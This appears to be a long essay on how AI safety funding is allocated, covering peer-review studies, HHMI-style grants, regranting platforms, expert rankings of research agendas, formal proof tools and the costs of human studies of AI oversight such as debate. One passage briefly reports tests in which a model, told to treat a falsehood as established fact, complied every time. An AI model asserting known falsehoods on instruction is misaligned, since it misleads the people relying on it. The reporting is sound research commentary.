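Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel one, other things being equal. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Among conventional proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. The estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores, those for proposals from inside the university, because the calculation needed details of the applicants' careers. The study also could not randomly assign novelty, so the most novel proposals may have scored lower because they were less promising.

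Applying this result to AI safety takes care, because a project's novelty is different from how easily its deliverables can be specified. New kinds of software can have clear milestones, while agent foundations research is hard to specify even though people have worked on it for years. The applicants in the experiment also submitted research ideas without promising a tool or a dataset. The result is a reason to worry about how reviewers would treat a radically new theory, but it doesn't show whether they would prefer a benchmark to an equally familiar study of human judges.

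More surprisingly, experts gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. The closest evaluators scored proposals roughly one point lower than the most distant ones did. The organisers had assigned proposals at random, so the difference came from the evaluators' expertise and not from the proposals. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists see more of a proposal's flaws.

If AI safety reviewers behave the same way, hiring a specialist in agent foundations might not help that agenda, since the specialist could be the harshest judge of its proposals. At Open Philanthropy, staff familiarity with a topic helped it get onto the list of 21 areas, but could then make the staff harder on applicants who proposed to work on it.

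Real committees may behave differently. Boudreau and colleagues discuss Li's study of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in which proposals citing committee members were more likely to win. The NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and discussed proposals together. Many AI safety grantmakers also know who is applying and often ask for references.

### Funding people for longer

Grant rules also affect what researchers do once they have the money. In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to support three projects. The reviewers liked two and strongly advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

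*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares two ways of funding American biologists. A standard NIH grant pays for a project with defined deliverables for three to five years, and the NIH is unforgiving of failure when the project comes up for renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appoints a scientist rather than funding a specific project, usually for five years at first, and lets them change direction. If HHMI ends the appointment, it keeps paying for another two years while the scientist looks for other funding.

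The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 early-career prize winners who relied on ordinary grants. To make the comparison fairer, Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier careers resembled those of the HHMI scientists. They estimated that an HHMI appointment led to 39% more papers overall and 97% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also estimated that it led to 35% more flops, defined as papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before the appointment.

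HHMI chose its scientists for their promise, so some would probably have excelled anyway. Selection is a harder way to explain their failures, because better scientists should fail less often, while people who take more risks should have both more successes and more failures. But HHMI also gave its scientists generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than the others. The study can't fully separate the effects of freedom and time from those of money.

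HHMI held its scientists to account, but later than the NIH would have. It ended about 16% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second. Results during the previous term affected the second decision much more than the first. This gives slow work like that of Wentworth's Alice more time to show results.

HHMI would not have helped Alice herself, because it appointed people who already had a strong record. The closest equivalent in AI safety would be a five-year salary for an established theorist. The HHMI scientists' output also took four or five years to exceed the comparison group's. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, from May 2026, reports that many employees of leading AI companies expect AI to take over AI research within a year or two. A funder who agrees can't wait five years for the benefits, but one who expects a longer transition has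 much more reason to copy HHMI.

### The price of a reviewer's time

Someone still has to choose the theorist, and funders are short of people to do it. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, who wrote *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected a new grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year. Over 1,800 working hours, that is about $17,000 an hour, so a $50,000 grant would get about three hours of the grantmaker's time.

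When time is scarcer than money, a sensible grantmaker compares projects by what each hour of investigation achieves. Suppose a benchmark team asks for $500,000 and takes 10 hours to assess, while a theory team asks for $100,000 and takes 20. Each hour of assessment then moves $50,000 for the benchmark and $5,000 for the theory. If the money would otherwise sit idle, the theory project has to achieve ten times as much per dollar to justify the time.

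The difficulty of judging the theory accounts for only a factor of two, and the small size of the request accounts for the remaining factor of five. Projects can therefore miss out on funding because they are cheap. This is a particular problem for agent foundations, where a researcher may need little beyond a salary.

Funders sometimes refuse projects because they are hard to assess. *ACX Grants Results 2025* describes a programme that supports AI safety and many other causes, and that funded 42 of 654 applications. The organisers turned down some good ideas because they couldn't evaluate them in enough depth to feel comfortable supporting them.

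The writer Scott Alexander questioned Muehlhauser's account of the shortage. He named five organisations that could use another $10 million, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research. He also noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient might consider such groups worth funding but below its bar, or might not have had time to look at them again. The new staff would spend most of their time planning and recruiting founders, not judging applications.

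Alexander's suggestion would distribute money faster, but mostly to existing groups. If past grants favoured evaluation, expanding the best-known groups could preserve the imbalance. Muehlhauser's approach could correct it if the staff look for founders in neglected agendas.

### Grants that need less of a specification

Funders can save time by letting a person who already knows the applicant decide alone, as Manifund's regrantors do. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, the programme has had a budget of $5.2 million since 2023, and Manifund asks donors to contribute 5% towards running costs. One regrantor, Joel Becker, paid the philosopher Rob Long $7,200 to research AI consciousness for five weeks instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

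Joseph Bloom received $25,000 for six months of independent research, during which he released SAELens, a widely used interpretability library. Someone who counted only the results might conclude that the funder had wanted a library, although the grant funded a person's research.

Manifund chose these examples in hindsight, while trying to raise money for the programme. They show that a short, loosely defined grant can succeed, but not how often. To find out, someone would have to compare all the regrants, including those that failed, with small grants from a conventional funder.

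Lightcone Commons is trying something similar with more money. Its application has four required parts: what the applicants are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and some logistical details (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Applicants can answer the first three however they like. Funders decide how much money to entrust to each evaluator, and no evaluator can veto another's choice.

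The lack of a veto helps projects that divide opinion. Suppose three reviewers give a theory project scores of 9, 4 and 4, and a benchmark 6, 6 and 6. A committee that averages scores prefers the benchmark, by 6 to about 5.7. On Lightcone Commons, the reviewer who gave the theory project a 9 can recommend it regardless of the other two.

Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3%. A $50,000 grant earns an evaluator $1,000, whether the assessment takes two hours or forty. Like the overworked grantmaker in the earlier example, evaluators therefore have a reason to prefer large projects they can judge quickly. Their main reason to take more care is that funders can move their money to another evaluator.

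A funder can also pay for the specification itself. *What's wrong with grantmaking* points out that an ordinary application requires one person to work out what the field lacks, design a project to fill that gap, and be the right person to run the project. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, separates these jobs. It pays $1,000 for an idea it publishes and $10,000 for a full published proposal, then helps look for someone to lead the project. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, wants to employ people full time to find and define neglected problems.

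For $10,000, an experienced psychologist might work out the recruitment, pay and test questions for a shared pool of human judges. Several teams could then compete to run it. The same approach could work for a multi-agent simulator or an auditing tool, but it would help agent foundations less, because stating the question precisely is often most of the research. *What's wrong with grantmaking* offers arguments but doesn't report how the resulting projects turned out.

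Prizes reward finished work, so the funder doesn't have to predict what a project will achieve. But entrants whose work fails go unpaid, and the judges need a way to tell which entry is best. Open Philanthropy recommended other funding sources to applicants, including SafeBench, a competition for safety benchmarks, and a British government bounty for new evaluations. Judges can run an evaluation to see whether it works, but they would have to rely on taste to choose the best definition of a goal.

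The medical school in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment paid for untested ideas, awarding $2,500 for each of the 12 proposals with the highest average scores. Reviewers had marked down the most novel ideas when they gave those scores.

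## What researchers say they lack

Many published complaints about AI safety funding are about money for research in general and have little to do with shared tools. Tom Barnes, who counted Open Philanthropy's grants in 2024, separated "direct" work, which aims to make systems safer today, from work that helps later, such as training people and testing models. He thought very few grants went to direct work. But he counted interpretability as direct, along with control, robustness and theory, so he was partly complaining that interpretability got too little. A reader added that Open Philanthropy paid for much of its work on training people from another budget, which would make the direct share even smaller.

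Some conceptual researchers ask for small sums. Farr, in *[Retroactive] Funding for developing new "substrate-flexible risk" threat model*, asked Manifund's donors for at least $10,920 after about a year of part-time, self-funded work on a new account of how AI could cause harm. In early February 2026, with 42 days left in the campaign, nobody had pledged anything. The year before, TransformerLens had raised $13,000 on the same site.

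Farr's empty donation page could reflect legibility bias, but other explanations also fit. Farr had already done the research, so donors could read the results and didn't need a specification or milestones. They may have found the work hard to judge, been unimpressed by it, preferred to pay for future work, or never seen the page. TransformerLens, by contrast, had hundreds of dependent projects and a donor who had created it.

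In one online exchange, a researcher who favours theory wanted far more money to go to talented newcomers working independently on the core difficulties of alignment, even at the expense of existing research. Another participant asked how to find out whether a theory was true. The researcher recommended looking at minds and thinking about them, mainly through introspection. A funder would struggle to tell whether someone was doing that well. The other participant thought theorists would be more likely to get funding if they could show that their ideas predicted something about real models.

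### Reviewers who understand the work

*Funding the unfundable*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by Anuar Kiryataim Contreras Malagón, describes language-model tests that draw on classical rhetoric and baroque poetry. In nine trials, Contreras Malagón told a model to treat a falsehood as established fact. The model complied every time, although it could identify the correct answer afterwards. Contreras Malagón argues that funders never evaluate such research because it fits no recognised category in grant calls and so "cannot be legibly submitted".

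The post describes no application that a funder turned down, so it is weak evidence about reviewers. A reviewer who understood the method might still object that the model was only following instructions. Forum readers gave the post a score of −3 and left no comments. Contreras Malagón had more success in a public contest for breaking AI models' safeguards, reaching 35th place on one leaderboard about a week after entering. Measurable results can exclude outsiders, but in this contest they allowed someone with no formal training in machine learning to prove a skill without persuading a reviewer that the approach made sense.

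A campaigner who had built up a group working with the US Congress on AI legislation made another complaint on the forum. The campaigner counted four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on AI safety grantmaking teams, and argued that such teams feel more comfortable funding research than advocacy. The campaigner also estimated that AI governance in the United States has three researchers for every advocate. By these figures, researchers make up 80% of the grantmaking teams and 75% of the field, a small difference. If the field has too few advocates, the make-up of the grantmaking teams may be as much a result of that shortage as a cause of it.

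The campaigner wants more measurement, with funders publishing a scoring sheet before anyone applies, as American homelessness programmes do. In one such programme, a project could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. The campaigner never learned how many meetings with officials or edits to bills the donors expected for their money, and a scoring sheet would have made that clear. But it would hinder Contreras Malagón, who wants a separate funding track for research that nobody can categorise. Both writers want better reviewing, but a funder couldn't satisfy both with the same rules.

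Some advocates may also be asking the wrong donor. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures, which provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said his team had looked for such projects for years and often recommended them to other donors, but that promising opportunities were scarcer than money. A rejected advocate could easily mistake the foundation's preference for a judgement that the project was weak or hard to measure.

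### Paying for upkeep

People who maintain interpretability and evaluation software also struggle for money. Johnny Lin spent personal funds to keep Neuronpedia online as an early three-month grant was running out. The $250,000 he later requested for a year included about $90,000 for taxes, $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases, and $3,000 a month for contractors and other help. That left $5,000 to $7,000 a month for living costs. Lin told Manifund's donors that the budget was close to the minimum for keeping the site running and left no spare money for adding large amounts of data.

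Neuronpedia later received donations from the Long-Term Future Fund, OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Manifund. Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia and SAELens, still has a public donation page. This is more support than most conceptual researchers can hope for, but raising money from so many sources is a lot of work for a small team.

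TransformerLens had a similar problem. Its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, answered users' questions on Slack as a volunteer, and a supporter urged Manifund's donors to fund his request in full. Evaluation software has also received small donations, including one of $19,703 from Neel Nanda to Inspect Evals, which is listed on Manifund.

A preference for projects whose results are easy to measure could leave maintainers short of money, because a new library has clear milestones, while good upkeep mostly prevents problems. A simpler explanation is that people can use free software without paying for its upkeep, and even unbiased funders might leave it unfunded if they expected another funder to pay.

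Users may not need more software. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI and safety, reports that open-source safety tools are multiplying so fast that developers may struggle to navigate them. It calls for research to map the existing tools and identify the gaps. A funder who agreed might fund a good directory of existing tools before funding new ones.

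### Missing tools and computing power

In *What open source tooling does AI safety research need*, Degen (2026) invited researchers to name the tools they wished existed. Degen asked what code they kept having to write again, which features their current tools lacked, and which experiments they couldn't run for lack of software. Degen, who had helped build TransformerLens 3.0, planned to collect answers until September 1, 2026, then publish a list by research field and seniority. The list would help newcomers choose useful projects, but it can't show whether researchers need tools more than salaries, because Degen asked only about tools.

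The evidence on computing power covers academic AI research as a whole. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Even if each processor had 80 gigabytes of memory, four would hold less than a third of the terabyte needed to run a model with 530 billion parameters. This shortage strengthens the case for shared services such as NDIF.

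### Time and participants

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They asked what held respondents back from research with people, including interviews and fieldwork as well as experiments. Respondents rated each obstacle from 0, for no effect, to 4, for a large one:

| Obstacle | Average rating |
|---|---|
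| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 |
| Effect on publication | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 |

In every discipline, researchers valued human studies more than they practised them. One interviewee lost a major grant and had to abandon a fully planned study, costing about $300,000, of how people interact with AI. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. The second figure presumably excludes salaries, so the true ratio is much smaller than 300 to one, but a student whose salary is already covered does face a choice between those two costs.

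In studies with human participants, shortages of time and money are hard to separate. One researcher had to recruit several times after scammers posed as qualified participants. Another, according to a colleague, wanted to give up large human studies and return to benchmarks, which can produce a good result in a few months. These complaints are a fairly direct argument for a shared pool of vetted participants.

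A pool wouldn't remove every obstacle. Some nonprofits and companies have no formal ethics review, and one nonprofit manager deals with this by paying for student fellowships at universities. Several junior researchers had supervisors or institutions that discouraged human studies or saw little value in them. One doctoral student planned to work on human questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Even with a grant, that student would still have to satisfy the supervisor.

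Bo and colleagues also think funders discourage proposals by describing their calls in technical terms, and they name the Alignment Project as an example. An interviewee who reviews grants was more hopeful, and had seen funders begin to include research on AI's social effects. The interviewees volunteered, so they probably liked human research more than most of their colleagues do.

### How experts rank the agendas

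Researchers with no grant application at stake might give a better idea of priorities. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, invited 515 specialists to assess 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Only 53 took part, between December 2024 and March 2025. They chose the areas they knew and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that solving each area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). They also rated how much they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements" in each area.

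O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average scores for importance and tractability, and ranked the 76 areas with at least three ratings on both. Asking for measurable advances builds a preference for legible work into the ranking. Sorting the same areas by importance alone removes it:

| Area | Published rank | Rank by importance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 5= |
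| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 7 | 14= |
| Multi-agent security | 8 | 7= |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 16= |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 14 | 23= |
| Debate | 32 | 27 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 39 | 19= |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 51 |
| Embedded agency | 59 | 58 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 59 |

Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Wentworth's imaginary Alice gave up on, climbs 20 places and overtakes evaluation methodology. Agent foundations hardly moves. Embedded agency, the study of how an agent can reason about itself as part of the world it acts in, ranks near the bottom either way. The respondents scored agent foundations fairly low on importance as well as tractability, so the word "measurable" can't explain its position. The threshold for severe harm may have counted against it, however,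 because an area that might prevent human extinction got no more credit than one that might prevent 100 deaths.

Interpretability is not a clear favourite. Feature and circuit analysis, the area closest to feature dictionaries, ranks one place below embedded agency, though research on whether interpretability methods can be trusted ranks far higher. Evaluation ranks near the top, with tests for dangerous chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities second and tests for deception and scheming third. Multi-agent research has two areas in the top ten, so if it is short of money, low regard among these specialists is unlikely to be the reason.

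The exact positions in the ranking mean little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, and all three gave it the maximum score. Seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, and their scores varied so much that a 95% confidence interval around the average of 3.43 runs from about 1.8 to the top of the scale. Respondents may also have favoured their own fields. The survey left out governance policy, and too few people rated auditing tools for them to appear in the ranking.

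The fourth-placed area covers software that tracks what AI agents do, so its rank does not show support for human oversight studies. Debate, which relies on human judges, ranked 28 places lower. O'Brien and colleagues still recommended that funders spend money within two years on scalable oversight tools, multi-agent testbeds and independent tests for dangerous capabilities.

O'Brien and colleagues thought the area had too little money for its importance, even though they knew about the British and American government institutes and the companies' own testing. Their view weighs against the objection that philanthropists need not fund tests that governments already run. It also suggests that the area could need more money even if it receives most of one funder's technical grants. Of the 31 respondents who prioritised work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five said the main bottleneck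 was a lack of funding for top talent.

Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* ranks shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response practices among the most cost-effective priorities, and says the field lacks common tools of this kind. Irregular works with AI companies on security, so it may benefit if others accept its priorities. Many of the measures it considers most important are larger and harder to carry out, and need governments or several companies to act together. A funder who compared only cost-effectiveness could easily pass over them.

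### The people nobody surveyed

Both large surveys probably missed people who left the field early. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written papers that exemplified each research area. Bo and colleagues recruited mostly from a conference, contacting attendees who met a minimum level of research activity, such as one published paper or a senior post. Someone who spent a year on a hard problem, published nothing and lost their funding would probably not have been invited to either survey.

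Researchers who left might complain more about funders than those who stayed, or they might have concluded that their problem was hopeless and been glad to leave. Others presumably moved to better-paid jobs at AI companies. Some people who stay are unhappy too. One forum commenter had recently met two people who had taken work "because that's where the jobs are", could tell it wouldn't matter, and had more or less burned out on it. In a survey of current researchers, those two would have counted as people whose agenda had funding.

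## Agent foundations and human studies of oversight

Agent foundations and scalable oversight both depend mainly on people. If funders avoid work that is hard to specify, they are likely to fund the well-defined parts of this work readily, such as a conference, and hesitate over the rest.

### Posts and meetings for theorists

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made agent foundations its focus in 2013. It shifted to more engineering-heavy research between 2017 and 2020, and then to policy and public communication, according to its 2024 strategy update. At the end of June 2024 it parted with its Agent Foundations team. MIRI (2024) explained that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered keeping the researchers as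 an independent group under its sponsorship, with restricted funding, but decided against it.

That decision is poor evidence of legibility bias. Soares and Yudkowsky knew the work well, and MIRI praised what the team had done. But the two thought the results would come too late, and a funder could reject a theory for the same reason even if every step were easy to check.

The researchers lost their salaries in the closure, but no shared tool was lost. Abram Demski, a member of the team, had been out of a job for a little over a month when *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) appeared. Talks about the team's future had taken up much of Demski's research time in the first half of the year, and job hunting and grant applications came next. Demski set up a page on Patreon, a site for regular donations, hoping to get money from people who already valued the work instead of repeatedly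 justifying it to grantmakers. One supporter promptly chose the $500 tier. Another reader proposed a tier of $10,000 a month, which they equated with an alignment researcher's full salary.

Demski studies when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep important properties, such as those that make it safe. The broader question is when one intelligence can trust another that it can't predict in detail. *Understanding Trust project update* (Demski, 2026) describes two papers. The first treated self-modification as a separate kind of action with known and certain effects. The second assumed that every action had some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. Demski calls the second paper an incremental improvement, but a grantmaker without the background would struggle to judge its value.

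The project relied on weekly meetings. Four mentees took part in spring 2025, and two of them became coauthors. Demski recorded most of the meetings to make public videos about the research, but found the recordings difficult to edit, and only two videos were online by January 2026. A part-time editor could have solved this problem for much less than a researcher's salary. Theorists lack small shared resources of this kind, and anyone could check that the videos had been published without understanding decision theory.

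Funders have paid for theorists to meet. According to Longterm Wiki's *Epistea — AI Safety Conference*, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $326,630 for the 2025 ILIAD conference on theoretical alignment research. It filed them under capacity building, so a search for agent foundations grants could easily miss them. Iliad, the organisation behind the series, planned its August 2026 conference for 150 to 200 people, with free tickets and help with travel for those who needed it. Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes a smaller, five-day meeting in Pittsburgh in March for about 35 specialists.

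A conference is easy to specify, because organisers can promise a date, a venue and a number of seats. A salary is just as easy at the start, but someone like Wentworth's imaginary Alice has difficulty when it comes up for renewal. A funder with a legibility bias might therefore keep paying for conferences while the people who attend them run out of money. Demski had secured grants and donations for 2025 and 2026, and at the start of 2026 was already raising money for 2027.

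Several of these researchers now have jobs again. Resolution has hired Demski, Jeremy Gillen, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni to continue research in the spirit of the MIRI team, as Gillen explains in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, so it is paying for a team close to the one MIRI gave up. If each of the five cost $300,000 a year, the team would use about 1% of the $160 million grant annually.

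Coefficient Giving backed an organisation that combines theory with experiments, and the organisation then hired the team, so Coefficient Giving didn't necessarily choose to fund agent foundations. Gillen also doubts that the team's work, or most other AI safety work, will be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and generally gives higher priority to slowing the race towards it. A grantmaker who ranked agent foundations below other projects would therefore be agreeing with a researcher in the field.

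Established theorists have mainly lacked jobs, and that shortage has eased. Newcomers like Alice still have to wait, because Resolution will soon recruit more experienced researchers but plans to hire interns and junior staff only later. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) may eventually offer newcomers another route. Its founders include cryptographers who want to define safety precisely and then design systems that provably meet the definition.

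### What proof checkers change

Until recently, a shared library of definitions and proofs would have been a minor convenience for agent foundations, but AI has made it more useful. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program checks that every step follows from the rules, so a reader who trusts that program doesn't have to trust the person or AI system that wrote the proof.

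On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, and OpenAI released its own later that day. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. The proofs show that as the grid grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate its permanent increases faster than any fixed power of the grid's width. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, noted that Lean certified the proofs well beyond the level mathematicians normally demand of a journal paper.

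Scott Aaronson, a leading expert on the subject, was still working out how the arguments worked. A funder could therefore have confirmed that a project had succeeded before the specialists fully understood its result. That removes a common objection to funding theory, at least when a project's goal is a proof.

VP ≠ VNP had an exact statement for more than 40 years before anyone proved it, while theorists of agency are often still looking for an exact statement of their problem. Suppose a researcher defines a trustworthy agent as one that never changes its goals, and proves that a certain design meets the definition. Lean can confirm the proof, but it can't detect the flaw in the definition, which would also count an agent with a terrible goal as trustworthy if it never changed that goal.

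As proofs become easier to produce, theorists will spend more of their time choosing definitions and explaining results. Aaronson gives an example from computer science, in which three researchers reported that AI had generated the main ideas of their paper. They then verified the argument and worked to simplify and clarify it. A funder with a legibility bias might now support theorists who have a conjecture to prove, but still turn away those who are working out what to conjecture.

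Theorists may also need much more computing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how a researcher at Resolution used AI agents to translate the resolution of singularities, a major result in geometry, into Lean. The researcher first worked with the agents on a 112-page plan that divided the proof into small steps. One agent then directed others that did the mathematics, wrote the Lean code and checked progress. The agents produced about 600,000 lines in roughly a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000.

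That is more than the $120,000 a year that Demski's reader considered a full salary. A theorist with a salary but no computing budget could now be at a real disadvantage. The finished code is also shared infrastructure, since later proofs can build on it, and Resolution has already used it to extend part of its theory of how neural networks learn. It is uncertain whether agent foundations will gain as much. Gillen, whose team joined Resolution partly to find out, thinks it is unclear how much AI will help.

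Some machine-written proofs are too long for anyone to read. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the AI proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Researchers who want to reuse parts of such a proof need software that can store it, search it and recheck it when something changes.

### A public funder of mathematical tools

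The British research agency ARIA is funding software of that kind through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. The programme pays for free tools for proving that AI-made software and control systems behave as intended. It is a good test of the complaint because it shows what a public funder does when it sets out to fund mathematical infrastructure.

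A proof of this kind has three parts. For an AI system that controls the pumps for a water tank, the first is a mathematical model of the tank, the pumps and the possible demand for water. The second is a specification, such as "the chance of an overflow in any year is below one in a million". The third is a certificate, a mathematical object showing that the system meets the specification. An AI may have to search for a long time to find a certificate, but a simple program can check it quickly.

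The theory projects are supposed to provide languages for writing all three. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18 of these projects, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how structures fit together. Together they are meant to produce "a single artefact that is a dissertation-length definition of these languages". One project, now closed, was Vanessa Kosoy's work in the agent foundations tradition on a mathematical theory of learning agents.

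So a funder can commission a definition. ARIA could do this because it knew other teams would build software on the result. Those teams will find out fairly quickly if the definition is ambiguous or omits something they need. A definition of "goal" or "trust" usually has no teams waiting to use it, and this may matter more to a cautious funder than whether the work is theoretical.

The infrastructure projects are equally ambitious. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's 2026 plan, proposes a database for many AI agents to use at once. It would accept a new theorem only with a valid proof, and recheck only what a change affected. Each agent could follow its own line of argument on a separate copy and merge the results later. These features are hard to build but fairly easy to test.

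In 2025 ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme moved money towards the tools. ARIA had planned to spend £18 million on adapting AI models to the programme's methods, but it cancelled the competition for that money shortly before applications closed. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected not to choose a winner because he thought ordinary AI progress would soon provide most of the abilities the winning team was meant to develop. Part of the £18 million could go to theory, so the change counts against the idea that public funders always move money away from theory.

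The programme's practical side has moved towards projects that are shorter and easier to check. ARIA dropped a planned call for uses in physical systems and switched its focus to cybersecurity, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains. Under the current call, ARIA wants teams to work in eight-week sprints to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs.

Legibility bias might have contributed to that, but ARIA had other reasons. AI was making cyberattacks easier, and Dalrymple thought results were needed sooner because timelines for AI's effects on society had shortened. Dalrymple also mentioned that information technology offers much faster feedback than physical systems. Favouring faster feedback is partly a preference for work people can check, which is sensible if there is little time to correct mistakes.

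A stronger objection is that companies may do some of this work without public money. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its researchers and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. They found bugs that people had missed for years. ARIA's theory projects look harder to replace than its cybersecurity projects because theory has fewer commercial buyers.

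Ammann lists maintenance, documentation and a community of contributors among the matters still to settle for after the programme ends. So a public body with £59 million has the same problem with upkeep as the volunteers who answered questions about TransformerLens.

The plan also includes oversight tools. Ammann wants software that lets a small team of people steer and audit a much larger group of AI agents, partly by directing the team's attention to the decisions that most need it. Lean can't establish whether such software works, because that depends on how well people make decisions when they use it.

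### How a human study of oversight works

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a typical study by Julian Michael and colleagues, tested whether a person could get the truth out of experts who might be lying. The participants included people with competitive debating experience, who acted as debaters and judges.

The judge chose between two answers to a question about a short story without having read it. Two debaters who could read the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations. The researchers compared this with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argued for one answer, and that answer was wrong half the time. They knew the correct answers because the questions came from an existing reading test.

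Judges chose correctly 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. Hiding the story let the researchers easily simulate a gap in knowledge. But a judge who hasn't read a story is in a different position from one who couldn't understand a scientific argument even with all the evidence available.

Other experiments with the same kind of reading question gave very different results. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that people did about equally well with and without the arguments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% in a baseline without debate.

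More recent studies are mixed as well. Salman Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already had strong opinions. Debate between two AI advisers improved accuracy by about 10% compared with a single adviser. The gain was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptical ones, so testing only one group would have given a misleading estimate of the overall effect.

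Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* (2025). Their participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. The simple oversight methods they tested brought no overall advantage, and people who researched an answer online became more confident in it even when it was wrong. The researchers also reanalysed earlier data and concluded that some methods had probably seemed effective because people knew things the models didn't. If so, the benefit will shrink as models improve, and researchers will have to repeat the studies.

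These results help with budgeting. Using the earlier formula for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a new study would need roughly this many judgements:

| Accuracy without and with the method | Judgements in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 88% | 35 |
| 74% and 84% | 256 |
| 74% and 77% | 3,220 |

The formula treats every judgement as independent, but one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number by

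1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is how strongly they are correlated. If each person makes eight judgements and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7. The study in the middle row would then need about 435 judgements from 55 people in each group.

A study that looks for a small improvement on a good method therefore needs far more judgements, but it may be more useful. Companies won't replace their current methods all at once, so many practical questions are about small improvements.

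### What a pool of judges would cost

A shared pool could supply questions as well as judges, and the questions can be the more expensive part. *GPQA* (2023), by David Rein and colleagues, is a set of very hard science questions. Experts in the relevant field answered 65% of them correctly, while skilled people from other fields answered 34%, despite having web access and spending more than half an hour per question on average. Oversight studies need this gap between experts and non-experts, but if experts miss a third of the questions, several of them have to check each answer before researchers can treat it as correct.

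Published pay rates give a starting point for a budget. Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, recommends paying them at least $12 an hour. Mercor said in October 2025 that experts on its platform earned more than $85 an hour on average. The numbers of people, the fees and the staff costs in this example are invented:

| Item | Cost | What a funder could fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
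| 2,000 non-specialist judges, 3 hours each at $12 | $72,000 | Headcount, pay and screening test |
| 100 experts, 20 hours each at $85 | $170,000 | Hours and subjects, but not how many questions survive checking |
| Recruitment fees, at a third of pay | $81,000 | The rate |
| Two staff for a year | $250,000 | Salaries and duties |
| 15% reserve for fraud, dropouts and repeat recruitment | $86,000 | An upper limit |
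| Total | $659,000 | |

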